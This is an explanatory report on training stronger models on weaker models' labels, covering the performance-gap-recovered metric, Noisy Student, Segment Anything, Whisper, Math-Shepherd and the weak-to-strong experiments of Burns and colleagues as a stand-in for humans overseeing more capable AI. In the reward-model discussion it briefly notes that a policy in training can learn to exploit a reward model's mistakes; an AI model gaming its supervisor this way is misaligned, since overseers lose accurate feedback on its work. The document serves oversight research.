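# Using weak models to label data for training stronger models

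## What does it mean to train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels?

A model usually learns a task from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. People write many of these labels, but another model can also write them, and that model is sometimes smaller, older or less capable than the one being trained. In that case, the model that writes the labels is called the weak model, or teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the strong model, or student.

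Developers and researchers train stronger models on weaker models' labels for two reasons. The first is data efficiency. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that collecting human preferences or annotations is slow and expensive. A small model labels text cheaply, so a developer may reach a given performance with fewer human labels. The second reason is safety. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the problem of humans acting as weak supervisors of models beyond their own capabilities. Researchers can experiment on this problem today by having a weak model stand in for the humans and label data for a strong one.

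### The procedure

Suppose an online shop wants to sort its product reviews by whether the customer was satisfied. It has two language models, a small one with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a large one with eight billion. Both have been through pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model gains a general command of language by learning to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Either model still needs fine-tuning to sort reviews reliably. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of training on examples of one task.

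The shop's staff read 2,000 reviews and label each one. These are clean labels, also called ground truth, which everyone involved treats as correct. The shop fine-tunes the small model on 1,000 of them and keeps the other 1,000 as a test set. The small model then labels 100,000 reviews that nobody has read. Its answers are weak labels, meaning that they are right more often than chance but not reliably. The shop fine-tunes the large model on those 100,000 reviews and the small model's answers, so the large model is never trained on the staff's labels. Both models then label the 1,000 test reviews, and the shop compares their answers with the clean labels. If the small model gets 60% right and the large one 75%, the large model has outperformed the only source of its labels. This result is called weak-to-strong generalization.

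Researchers run the same steps on datasets in which every example already has a clean label, and they hide some of those labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that established the setup, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) split each language dataset in half, fine-tuned the teacher on one half and had it label the other. They kept examples that shared a question or a premise in the same half so that the teacher did not label near-copies of its training data. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a teacher and a student of the sizes in the shop example. Its account lists four separate portions of data: one with clean labels for training the teacher, one with weak labels for training the student, a validation portion with weak labels for deciding when to stop the student's training, and a test portion with clean labels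 for measuring all the models. The validation labels have to be weak because stopping when accuracy on clean labels peaks would let the student benefit from information that the setup is meant to withhold.

### What a label contains

Weak labels are one kind of pseudo-label. A pseudo-label is any model prediction used as a training label, whatever the size of the model that made it. If the large model labelled reviews for the small one, its labels would be pseudo-labels but not weak labels.

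Labels also differ in how much they record. For the review "Arrived in two days and broke in three", the small model may assign a probability of 0.7 to "satisfied" and 0.3 to "dissatisfied", perhaps because it puts too much weight on the prompt delivery. A soft label records both probabilities, while a hard label records only the more likely answer, "satisfied". The clean label is "dissatisfied", so both labels favor the wrong answer, but the soft one still includes the 0.3 probability given to the correct one. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard ones for chess puzzles, where the teacher supplied a single move.

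The usual training objective, cross-entropy, makes the difference concrete. If the teacher's probability for "satisfied" is *p* and the student's is *q*, the student's loss on that review is

$$L = -\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so a soft label of 0.7 pulls the student towards 0.7, while the corresponding hard label pulls it towards 1. Either way, the objective does not reward the student for getting the review right. A student that fitted its training signal perfectly would reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so we need to explain how a student can do better than its teacher.

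Soft labels become more informative as the number of possible answers grows. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the example of a photograph of a BMW: a good classifier is very unlikely to take it for a garbage truck, yet far less likely still to take it for a carrot. Those small probabilities record what resembles what. Because they are often too small to affect training, Hinton and colleagues flattened them with a "temperature" *T*. The model first computes a raw score *z* for each answer, and the probability of answer *i* is

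$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

If two answers' raw scores differ by 4, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 98% and 2%, and a temperature of 4 gives about 73% and 27%. One of their experiments shows how much information such labels can carry. They trained a small network to match a larger one on images of handwritten digits, after removing every image of a 3 from the training data. Once they had corrected the small network's tendency to avoid answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

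The errors in weak labels also have a structure. A tired staff member who occasionally hits the wrong key makes random mistakes, unrelated to the review's content. But a small model that misses sarcasm makes a systematic error, which depends on the input and recurs with every sarcastic review. For this reason, Burns and colleagues describe the errors in weak supervision as much harder to address than uniform noise.

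### What makes a model weak

The simplest way to distinguish a weak model from a strong one is by the number of parameters. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) defines weak and strong by a model's initial capacity, which it specifies by size; its smallest teacher has 0.6 billion parameters and its largest student 14 billion. A model can also be weak because less computation went into its pretraining. Burns and colleagues compared models from one family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. A weak model can also be an older one, usually trained with an inferior method. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for models pretrained with DINO, a method published in 2021.

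None of these criteria is a score on the task at hand. A small model fine-tuned on reviews may well sort them better than a large model that has not been, but it is still the weak model of the pair. Goel and colleagues ask how a 60% accurate student, trained on the labels of a 70% accurate teacher, can end up 75% accurate. Part of the usual answer is that a pretrained model's score before fine-tuning can understate its ability. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports notably poor results for Llama 2 70B, a large open model, on two sets of mathematics problems before any fine-tuning, and interprets them as a sign that the model's capabilities had not yet been fully realised. Getting a pretrained model to apply an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one, is called elicitation.

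### Larger, equal and smaller teachers

Training one model on another's outputs predates the weak-to-strong setup, and for most of that history the teacher was the better model. In distillation, a student learns to match a teacher's output probabilities, usually so that a small model can do the work of one that is too slow or expensive to run for many users. Hinton and colleagues reported that a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits, while a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's output probabilities, it made 74. In distillation, a student that comes this close to its teacher is a success, even though it is still slightly worse.

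Teacher and student can also be the same size. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained students with the same design and number of parameters as their teachers, and found that the students outperformed the teachers significantly on both image and language tasks. A more common use of equal size is self-training, in which a model learns from its own or its predecessor's predictions on unlabelled data. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, describe the standard loop:

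1. Train a classifier on the few clean labels available.
2. Let it label the unlabelled examples on which its confidence exceeds a threshold.
3. Add those examples to the training set and train a new classifier on everything.
4. Repeat until no unlabelled examples remain, or none passes the threshold.

The threshold matters because, according to the survey, a classifier that labelled the whole pool in the first round would produce a copy of itself. It is also hard to set, because a low threshold lets in many wrong labels and a very high one relies on confidence scores that a small clean dataset may have skewed.

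In weak-to-strong training, the teacher is the smaller or less capable model. The method also differs from self-training because the student in a strict weak-to-strong experiment trains only on weak labels, while self-training keeps the clean labels in the training set throughout the loop. Burns and colleagues similarly distinguish their work from that of Furlanello and colleagues, whose students had access to clean labels and started from random parameters instead of a pretrained model.

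Distillation and weak-to-strong training also have different criteria for success. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three relations within one mathematical model. It measures distillation by comparing the student with the same student trained on clean labels, but in the weak-to-strong case it requires the student's error to be lower than the teacher's. A student that falls short of its teacher can therefore still have been worth training in distillation, but by definition it has failed at weak-to-strong generalization.

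### The strong ceiling and the performance gap recovered

The shop's large model reached 75% against the small model's 60%. Whether that is a good result depends on how well the large model could have done. Researchers find out by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the strong model on clean labels, and they call its performance the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced, is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the ceiling's gain over the teacher:

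$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the strong ceiling in the review task is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. The student's performance is halfway between the teacher's and that of a strong model trained on clean labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had been trained on clean labels. The shop could not calculate its PGR, since it has no clean labels for the 100,000 reviews. PGR is used in experiments where researchers have clean labels but withhold them from the student.

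PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It is negative when the student scores below its teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a PGR of −10.76% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, for a student trained on labels from the small model GPT-2 with an extra loss term to encourage confidence. PGR can exceed 1 because the ceiling is only the score of one particular training run, which a student can beat. The ratio becomes uninformative when the teacher's score and the ceiling are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its results because teacher, student and ceiling all had almost perfect scores on them.

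### What PGR leaves out

The PGR formula leaves out the student's performance before training. Suppose the shop's large model, before any fine-tuning, could already tell whether a test review came from a satisfied customer 75% of the time. Training on the weak labels would then have added nothing, but the PGR would still be 0.5. If the model had started at only 55%, the same PGR would represent a gain of 20 points, from 55% to 75%.

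Both situations occur in published work. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using their smallest Qwen3 model to label data for their largest. Goel and colleagues averaged their results over 15 datasets and 12 pairs of models, and used teachers that had been fine-tuned on the task. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the accuracies above them.

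| | Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 79.2% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 75.1% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| PGR | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Share of the gain available to the untrained student | 0.87 | 0.66 |

In the left-hand column, the student was almost 27 points ahead of its teacher before training on any weak labels. Putting its untrained score into the PGR formula gives 0.78, so most of the 0.97 PGR does not come from the labels. In the right-hand column, the student started behind its teacher and overtook it after training. Its PGR is less than half as large, although it gained slightly more from training, 7.4 points compared with 6.6 for the student in the left-hand column.

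Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring from the untrained student instead of the teacher, as in the last row. However, an untrained model's score depends heavily on how one asks the question. On their chess puzzles, every model scored 0.0% before training, so the measure reduces to the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling's. Burns and colleagues knew that a high PGR might partly reflect how easy the tasks were for the strong model. On seven of their language tasks they tried prompting, which means giving a model instructions or a few worked examples in its input without changing its parameters. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to their fine-tuned performance on many of the tasks.

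PGR also doesn't measure whether the shop would have done better by skipping the small model and fine-tuning the large one directly on the 1,000 clean labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines an "outperforming ratio" for this comparison, which divides the error of a strong model trained on the small clean set by the error of the student trained on weak labels. A ratio below 1 means that direct training gives the better model, and it also saves the computation spent on labelling. If the large model reached 80% accuracy after training on the staff's 1,000 labels, the shop would have done better without the 100,000 weak ones, and the PGR would still be 0.5.

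## Where have smaller or earlier models already labelled data for larger ones?

In many of the best-known cases of one model labelling data for another, the teacher was at least as large as the student. Smaller teachers have labelled data for larger students too, notably in image classification and in the grading of mathematical solutions. In those cases, the developers also kept hand-labelled examples in the training data or checked the teacher's work against an answer key.

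### Origins in self-training

The oldest form of the practice is self-training, in which a model repeatedly labels data and is retrained on those labels. *Cordyceps@LT-EDI* (2023), a paper on detecting signs of depression in social media posts, credits the technique to Scudder (1965), and Amini and colleagues also place his work among the earliest. By their summary, Scudder's method used a single binary classifier with a fixed threshold for accepting its labels. *The Automated Inspection of Opaque Liquid Vaccines* (2020) instead credits David Yarowsky, who in 1995 used self-training to determine the meaning of ambiguous words, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverside or a financial institution. He started with only a few labelled examples.

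In 2013 Lee used pseudo-labels to train a neural network to classify images. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the first use of pseudo-labels in deep learning for computer vision. The network labelled images for itself during training, without a separate teacher, so its labels could change as it learned. None of these early methods needed a student larger than its teacher.

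### Which model was larger?

Accounts of pseudo-labelling often group smaller, equal and larger teachers together. Kage and colleagues define pseudo-labels broadly enough to cover distillation as well as self-training. In speech recognition, OpenAI's transcription model Whisper large-v2 labelled training data for at least two later models, neither of them larger than itself. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes training a smaller, distilled model on large-v2's transcripts of 21,170 hours of speech. According to the model card (the developer's public description) of OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, large-v2 also transcribed most of the training audio for large-v3, which has the same number of parameters.

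Three other projects are often cited alongside Whisper. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained models to name what a photograph shows. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, trained a model to outline the objects in an image. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, trained models to grade each step of a mathematical solution. The table compares the teacher and student in each project. Two of the projects appear twice because the relation between them changed during the work.

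| | Teacher | Student | Clean labels in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, first round | 66 million parameters | 480 million | 1.3 million labelled photographs |
| Xie and colleagues, later rounds | 480 million | 480 million | The same photographs |
| Mintun and colleagues, first stage | Smaller image encoder | Larger image encoder | People worked on every mask |
| Mintun and colleagues, final stage | Largest encoder | Largest encoder | None by default |
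| Whisper large-v3 | 1.55 billion | 1.55 billion | None described; a fifth of the audio had imperfect labels from other sources |
| Shao and colleagues | 7 billion | 34 and 70 billion | Correct final answers, but no human labels for the steps |

### Noisy Student

Xie and colleagues wanted to supplement ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories, with unlabelled photographs. They took about 300 million from JFT, a private collection, and ignored its labels. They ran EfficientNet-B0, a very small classifier with 5.3 million parameters, on these photographs and kept those it classified with confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per category. They then duplicated some to fill the sparser categories. The final set had 81 million different photographs, or 130 million including duplicates.

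The teacher was EfficientNet-B7, which scored 85.0% on ImageNet after training on the clean labels. It gave each new photograph a soft label. The student, EfficientNet-L2, had about seven times as many parameters and started from scratch. Each training batch contained 14 pseudo-labelled photographs for every clean one, so about 7% of the labels were clean. But the clean set was a hundred times smaller, so each clean photograph appeared about seven times as often as each pseudo-labelled one. Training ended with a short round on clean photographs alone, at a higher resolution.

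The student reached 87.6%, compared with 85.5% for an L2 trained only on the clean labels. Xie and colleagues then used this student as the teacher for a new L2, which reached 88.1%, and repeated the step with 28 pseudo-labelled photographs per clean one to reach 88.4%. The round in which a smaller model taught a larger one thus produced 2.1 of the 2.9 points gained, and equal-size self-training added the other 0.8. The gain was much larger on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that cause classifiers to fail, where accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

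We can't calculate a PGR from these figures because they lack a strong ceiling. That would be an L2 trained on clean labels for the same JFT photographs, and Xie and colleagues had clean labels only for ImageNet. The 2.9 points therefore combine the benefit of the teacher's labels with the benefit of training on many more photographs.

The method's name comes from the noise that Xie and colleagues added while the student was learning. They distorted its photographs, for example by rotating them or changing their contrast, and randomly switched off parts of its network. The teacher labelled undistorted photographs with its whole network active, so the student had to give the same answers under worse conditions. Xie and colleagues reasoned that without noise, the student would only learn to copy the teacher's soft labels. They tested this with a teacher and student of the same size, EfficientNet-B5.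 Training on clean labels alone gave 84.0% accuracy, adding pseudo-labels with noise gave 85.1%, and adding them without noise gave 84.3%. When they used only 1.3 million unlabelled photographs, the student without noise scored 83.2%, slightly below the 83.3% of a model trained on clean labels alone.

Xie and colleagues also concluded that a large student matters, because a larger student consistently did better than a smaller one with the same teacher. Part of that advantage comes from the larger model's greater ability. The following figures, from several of their experiments, separate out that part by comparing each student with the same model trained only on clean labels.

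| Student | Clean labels only | Smaller teacher | Teacher of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.1% |

The B1 student beat its smaller teacher, which scored 77.3%, by 2.2 points, but it would have won by 1.9 points without any pseudo-labels. Labels from a smaller model helped in all three cases, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, but labels from a model of the student's own size helped more. A developer who can train a large teacher therefore has little reason to prefer a small one, unless labelling with the large one is too expensive.

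The clean labels were essential to these results. When Xie and colleagues trained a B0 student on pseudo-labelled photographs alone, it scored 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a B0 trained on clean labels. Fine-tuning it on the clean photographs afterwards raised its score to 77.5%, and mixing both kinds of data from the start gave 77.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute the low first score to differences between the JFT and ImageNet photographs, so it does not show that the labels were poor. But the low score does make Noisy Student's success weak evidence about students trained without any clean labels.

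They also found that hard pseudo-labels could reduce accuracy for photographs the teacher was unsure about, while soft ones remained useful. In another experiment, with B4 as both teacher and student, a sixteenth of the pseudo-labelled data gave almost the same accuracy as all of it (83.9% compared with 84.0%).

### Segment Anything

Mintun and colleagues, at Meta, needed a different kind of label. A segmentation model marks which pixels of an image belong to an object, and the result is called a mask. Masks take people a long time to draw, and the web does not supply them in large numbers as it does captions. The researchers therefore built the dataset and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) together, in three stages:

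1. **Assisted-manual.** Professional annotators clicked on an object, SAM proposed a mask, and the annotators could refine it with a digital brush and eraser. SAM started out trained on public datasets, and the researchers retrained it six times on the new masks alone. The average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. This stage produced 4.3 million masks from 120,000 images.
2. **Semi-automatic.** The software filled in the masks that it could detect with confidence, and annotators added the objects it had missed. These were harder, and the average time rose back to 34 seconds. The researchers retrained SAM five more times and collected another 5.9 million masks.
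3. **Fully automatic.** SAM received a grid of 32 by 32 points on each of 11 million images and predicted masks for the objects at each point. The researchers kept masks with high predicted quality that changed little when they varied the cut-off for including a pixel, and then removed duplicates. This produced 1.1 billion masks.

During the first stage, the researchers also replaced SAM's image encoder, the part that processes the picture, moving from ViT-B to ViT-H, the smallest and largest of the three sizes they tested. A larger model therefore learned from masks that a smaller one had helped to make, but annotators were still directing and correcting the work. The encoder had reached its final size by the time SAM labelled images without them, so the billion automatic masks are an example of equal-size self-training.

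The final stage is unusual because the students needed no clean labels in their training set. Mintun and colleagues got the best results by using the masks from all three stages and repeating the human-assisted ones ten times as often. Training on the automatic masks alone lowered accuracy by only about half a point, measured by intersection over union (the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover), and they made this the default because it was simpler. The students still depended indirectly on human judgement, because their teacher was trained on about ten million masks that annotators had helped to make.

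To check the automatic masks, the researchers asked annotators to improve all of the roughly 50,000 masks in 500 images. In 94% of cases, the original and improved versions overlapped by more than 90%. Earlier work had estimated the overlap between two human annotators at 85 to 91%. The comparison probably favors SAM, because the annotators were editing its masks, whereas two people who each draw a mask from scratch are more likely to differ.

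### Speech recognition

Whisper large-v3 was trained on 1 million hours of "weakly labelled" audio and 4 million hours transcribed by its predecessor, large-v2, which therefore labelled 80% of the audio. On the model card, "weakly labelled" refers to noisy labels of any origin, a broader meaning than in this report. That meaning also covers the output of systems such as Snorkel, which combine labels from hand-written rules.

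According to OpenAI, large-v3 makes 10 to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. The student therefore outperformed an earlier model of the same size, but the model card does not show how much of the improvement came from the labels. OpenAI also gave large-v3 more detailed audio input, with 128 frequency bands instead of 80, and the card includes no results for a version trained without the pseudo-labelled audio. It does not describe how OpenAI filtered the transcripts, if it did.

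*Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label* (2022) compares three speech recognition models from Google. The baseline, trained on 575,000 hours of transcribed English, got 4.5% of words wrong on voice searches. A model that also learned from 1.15 million hours of untranscribed audio got 4.3% wrong, and a student that used this model as its teacher got 4.1% wrong. On longer recordings, mostly of natural conversation, the error rates were 2.4%, 2.3% and 2.1%, respectively.

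Whisper large-v3 has since produced training labels itself. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of speech data for the official languages of the European Union, includes Whisper's transcripts of 441,000 hours of audio. They make up nearly half of the collection and cover 23 of the 24 languages. The transcripts were published partly to spare other institutions the cost and energy of transcribing the same recordings again. Developers may use the collection to train models smaller or larger than Whisper, so the same labels can be used for distillation or for weak-to-strong training.

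### Step labels for mathematical reasoning

Math-Shepherd is a clearer example of a small model labelling data for a large one. The models trained on its labels are reward models, which score other models' outputs. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, and developers can train it cheaply by checking final answers against an answer key. A process reward model scores every step, which helps locate mistakes, but someone has to label the steps, and people who can do this for difficult mathematics are expensive.

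Shao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a 7-billion-parameter model that finishes incomplete solutions, which they call a completer. To label a step, they gave the completer the solution up to and including that step and had it write *N* different endings. They then compared the final answers *a*₁ to *a*<sub>N</sub> with the correct answer *a*\*. A soft label for the step is the fraction of endings that were right:

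$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*).$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues used eight endings per step, so if three reached the correct answer, the soft label would be 0.375 and the hard label 1. They trained their reward models on hard labels, which were easier to fit into standard training software, and found no substantial difference in performance between the two kinds of label.

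The completer attempts the rest of the problem from a given step, and the answer key determines whether it succeeded, so the completer never has to judge the step itself. This explains how a 7-billion-parameter model could provide useful labels for reward models five and ten times its size. It also creates two predictable errors. The method labels a good step as bad if the completer is too weak to finish the problem from there, and it labels a bad step as good if one of the endings recovers from the mistake. Shao and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of relatively simple mathematics problems, and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four endings per step. Accuracy fell when they added more endings, which they attribute to false positives.

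That 86% comes from a completer with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the one that labelled the training data. In the researchers' tests, larger completers produced better labels, as did completers that had already trained on the questions. When the researchers removed the 160 test questions from a completer's training data, its labels became markedly worse. The method may therefore work less well on new problems than on familiar ones from a training set.

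Even so, the resulting reward models were useful. Math-Shepherd had a 70-billion-parameter model write 256 solutions to each GSM8K problem and compared ways of choosing between them. The most common answer was right 88.0% of the time. Choosing with an outcome reward model raised this to 91.8%, and choosing with Math-Shepherd's process reward model raised it to 93.2%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training on the automatic labels also gave better results than training on PRM800K, which people had labelled step by step. But the automatic dataset was four times as large, and the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4, whose writing differs from that of the open models in the test, so the result doesn't show that a small model labels steps better than a person does.

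*DuaShepherd* (2025) combined the two sources by training one reward model on PRM800K and another on Math-Shepherd's data, then using both to label new solutions. A third reward model learned from these labels to predict both whether a step is correct and whether it can still lead to the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of the field, notes that automatic step labels can still be worse than those from people or from language models asked to judge the steps directly. Filtering the labels by consensus can make them more reliable.

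### Small reward models and larger policies

A reward model can also act as a teacher during reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes solutions, and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring solutions more likely, so each score is a kind of label for the policy's own text. Because the reward model has to score a great many solutions, a small one would take much less compute to run than a large one.

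Shao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning experiments in which the reward model and the policies all had 7 billion parameters. With rewards for each step, Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Shao and colleagues suggest that after training, the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy. Before training, using the reward model to choose among 256 solutions on MATH gave 37.3%, compared with 35.1% from taking the most common answer. After training, the reward model gave 41.1% and the most common answer 42.3%, although the reward model still had a one-point advantage on GSM8K. PRIME, a later method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new solutions during training.

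Shao and colleagues also paired reward models and solution writers of different sizes. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions, the results were worse than taking the most common answer. They concluded that the reward model should be the more powerful of the two. Their main results on MATH suggest a less strict rule, because a 34-billion-parameter reward model raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.4% to 44.5% by choosing among its solutions. The smaller model may have been the stronger one on this task, since it was built on Llemma, which is designed for mathematics, while the larger was built on the general-purpose Llama 2. Both comparisons only involved choosing among finished solutions. They did not train any policy larger than its reward model, and during training a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

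## What happens when a large language model is fine-tuned on a small one's labels?

In the projects above where a smaller model taught a larger one, the developers also used clean labels or an answer key. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large language models on a smaller model's labels alone, and the larger model outperformed the smaller one in nearly every case. The largest model they fine-tuned, GPT-4, is now several generations old, but later researchers have applied the same design to other models and harder tasks.

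### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues used a series of models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. They describe the smaller ones by comparison with OpenAI's earlier models, so their "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself. They set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing their methods, which reduces the risk that they tuned the methods to the final test.

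"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses three kinds of task. For the language tasks, it turns 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question becomes several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and asking whether it is correct. The two labels are balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

In the chess task, a model read the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and labelled another 50,000 for the student. In the reward modelling task, a model had to predict which of two responses a person had preferred, using data that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. The teacher gave the two responses scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and its soft label was the probability that the second was better:

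$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(r_1-r_2)}.$$

The table shows the PGR from ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, and which of the researchers' additional methods helped most.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when the models were close in size | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
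| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | Little change |
| Most helpful addition | Confidence loss | Intermediate models | Extra training on the text of the responses |

With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the performance gap on the language tasks. The chess results were less encouraging. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by good players, so the large models could solve puzzles before fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker teachers scored lower after fine-tuning than before it, even though performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive in almost all experiments.

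The poor result on reward modelling matters because developers use reward models to train assistants such as ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback may work poorly for models much more capable than the people giving it.

Similar questions may also have appeared in the language models' pretraining data, which would make the right answers easier to elicit. The side experiment with AlexNet avoids this problem because the DINO models were pretrained without image labels. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet's labels to train a simple classifier on the internal representations of each of two DINO models. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly, and the students scored 60.7% and 64.2%. Their ceilings were 63.7% and 74.9%, so the PGRs were 0.58 and 0.42.

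### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. If *p* is again the teacher's probability for "satisfied" and *q* the student's, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(q,\hat q_t),$$

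where CE is the cross-entropy loss from the first section, with the label written second. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's label. In the second term, *q̂ₜ* is the student's own prediction turned into a hard label: 1 if *q* is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. The weight *α* determines how much the student's own opinion counts.

The loss is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a mixed label, (1 − *α*)*p* + *αq̂ₜ*. For example, the teacher gave a probability of 0.7 that the customer who wrote "Arrived in two days and broke in three" was satisfied. Suppose the student puts that probability at 0.2, which a threshold of 0.5 converts to a hard label of 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.7, and so towards the wrong answer. With *α* at 0.75, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175, so the student becomes slightly more confident that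 the customer was dissatisfied. The method depends on the student's judgement, because it reinforces the student's mistakes in the same way.

Two details limit the risk. The weight *α* starts at 0, so the student learns mainly from the teacher's labels at first, and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold is also adjusted so that exactly half of the examples in each batch count as "satisfied". This is appropriate only because the researchers had balanced the datasets. A shop with mostly satisfied customers would have to estimate the proportion from the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues consider the mechanism practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

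On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher, a GPT-2-level model, and the largest student, GPT-4. In the announcement of the work, Burns and colleagues place the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and add that the method does not work on ChatGPT preference data. For smaller students, the confidence loss performed slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

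### Overfitting and early stopping

If a student gradually learns to copy its teacher's mistakes, its accuracy on clean labels should peak and then fall during training. Burns and colleagues observed this when the student was much larger than the teacher. On the reward modelling task, accuracy often started to drop well before the student had seen every training example once, so the student was overfitting to the teacher's errors in general, not to examples it had seen repeatedly.

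To measure the damage, the researchers checked how well each student would have done if training had stopped at its best score on the clean test labels. On the language tasks, stopping there raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with using weak labels to decide when to stop. On reward modelling, the gain was about 0.05. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

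Using clean labels to decide when to stop training breaks the experiment's premise that the student has none. The shop, which only wants a good classifier, could reasonably set aside a few hundred of the staff's labels for this purpose, as long as it tests the model on others. The confidence loss provides part of the same benefit without any clean labels. For large gaps between teacher and student on the language tasks, stopping based on clean rather than weak labels raised PGR by 0.15 with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

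A few clean labels can also help after a model has been fine-tuned on weak ones. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on clean labels from several language tasks. The probe averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on clean labels. Its accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on clean ones. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

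### Intermediate models and extra preparation

On chess puzzles, performance gap recovered (PGR) was high when teacher and student were close in size and low when they were far apart. This suggests bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for an even larger one.

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping with two intermediate models between the teacher and the final student, using a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at every step. Larger students kept improving with this method, whereas under ordinary fine-tuning the improvement stopped as students became much larger than the teacher. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, where a larger gap between the models had not reduced PGR.

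For reward modelling, the researchers had the student learn to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations before training on the weak labels. This text included the bad responses, and the student wasn't told which responses people preferred. This step raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same preparation. Combined with early stopping based on clean labels, it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up useful information from them.

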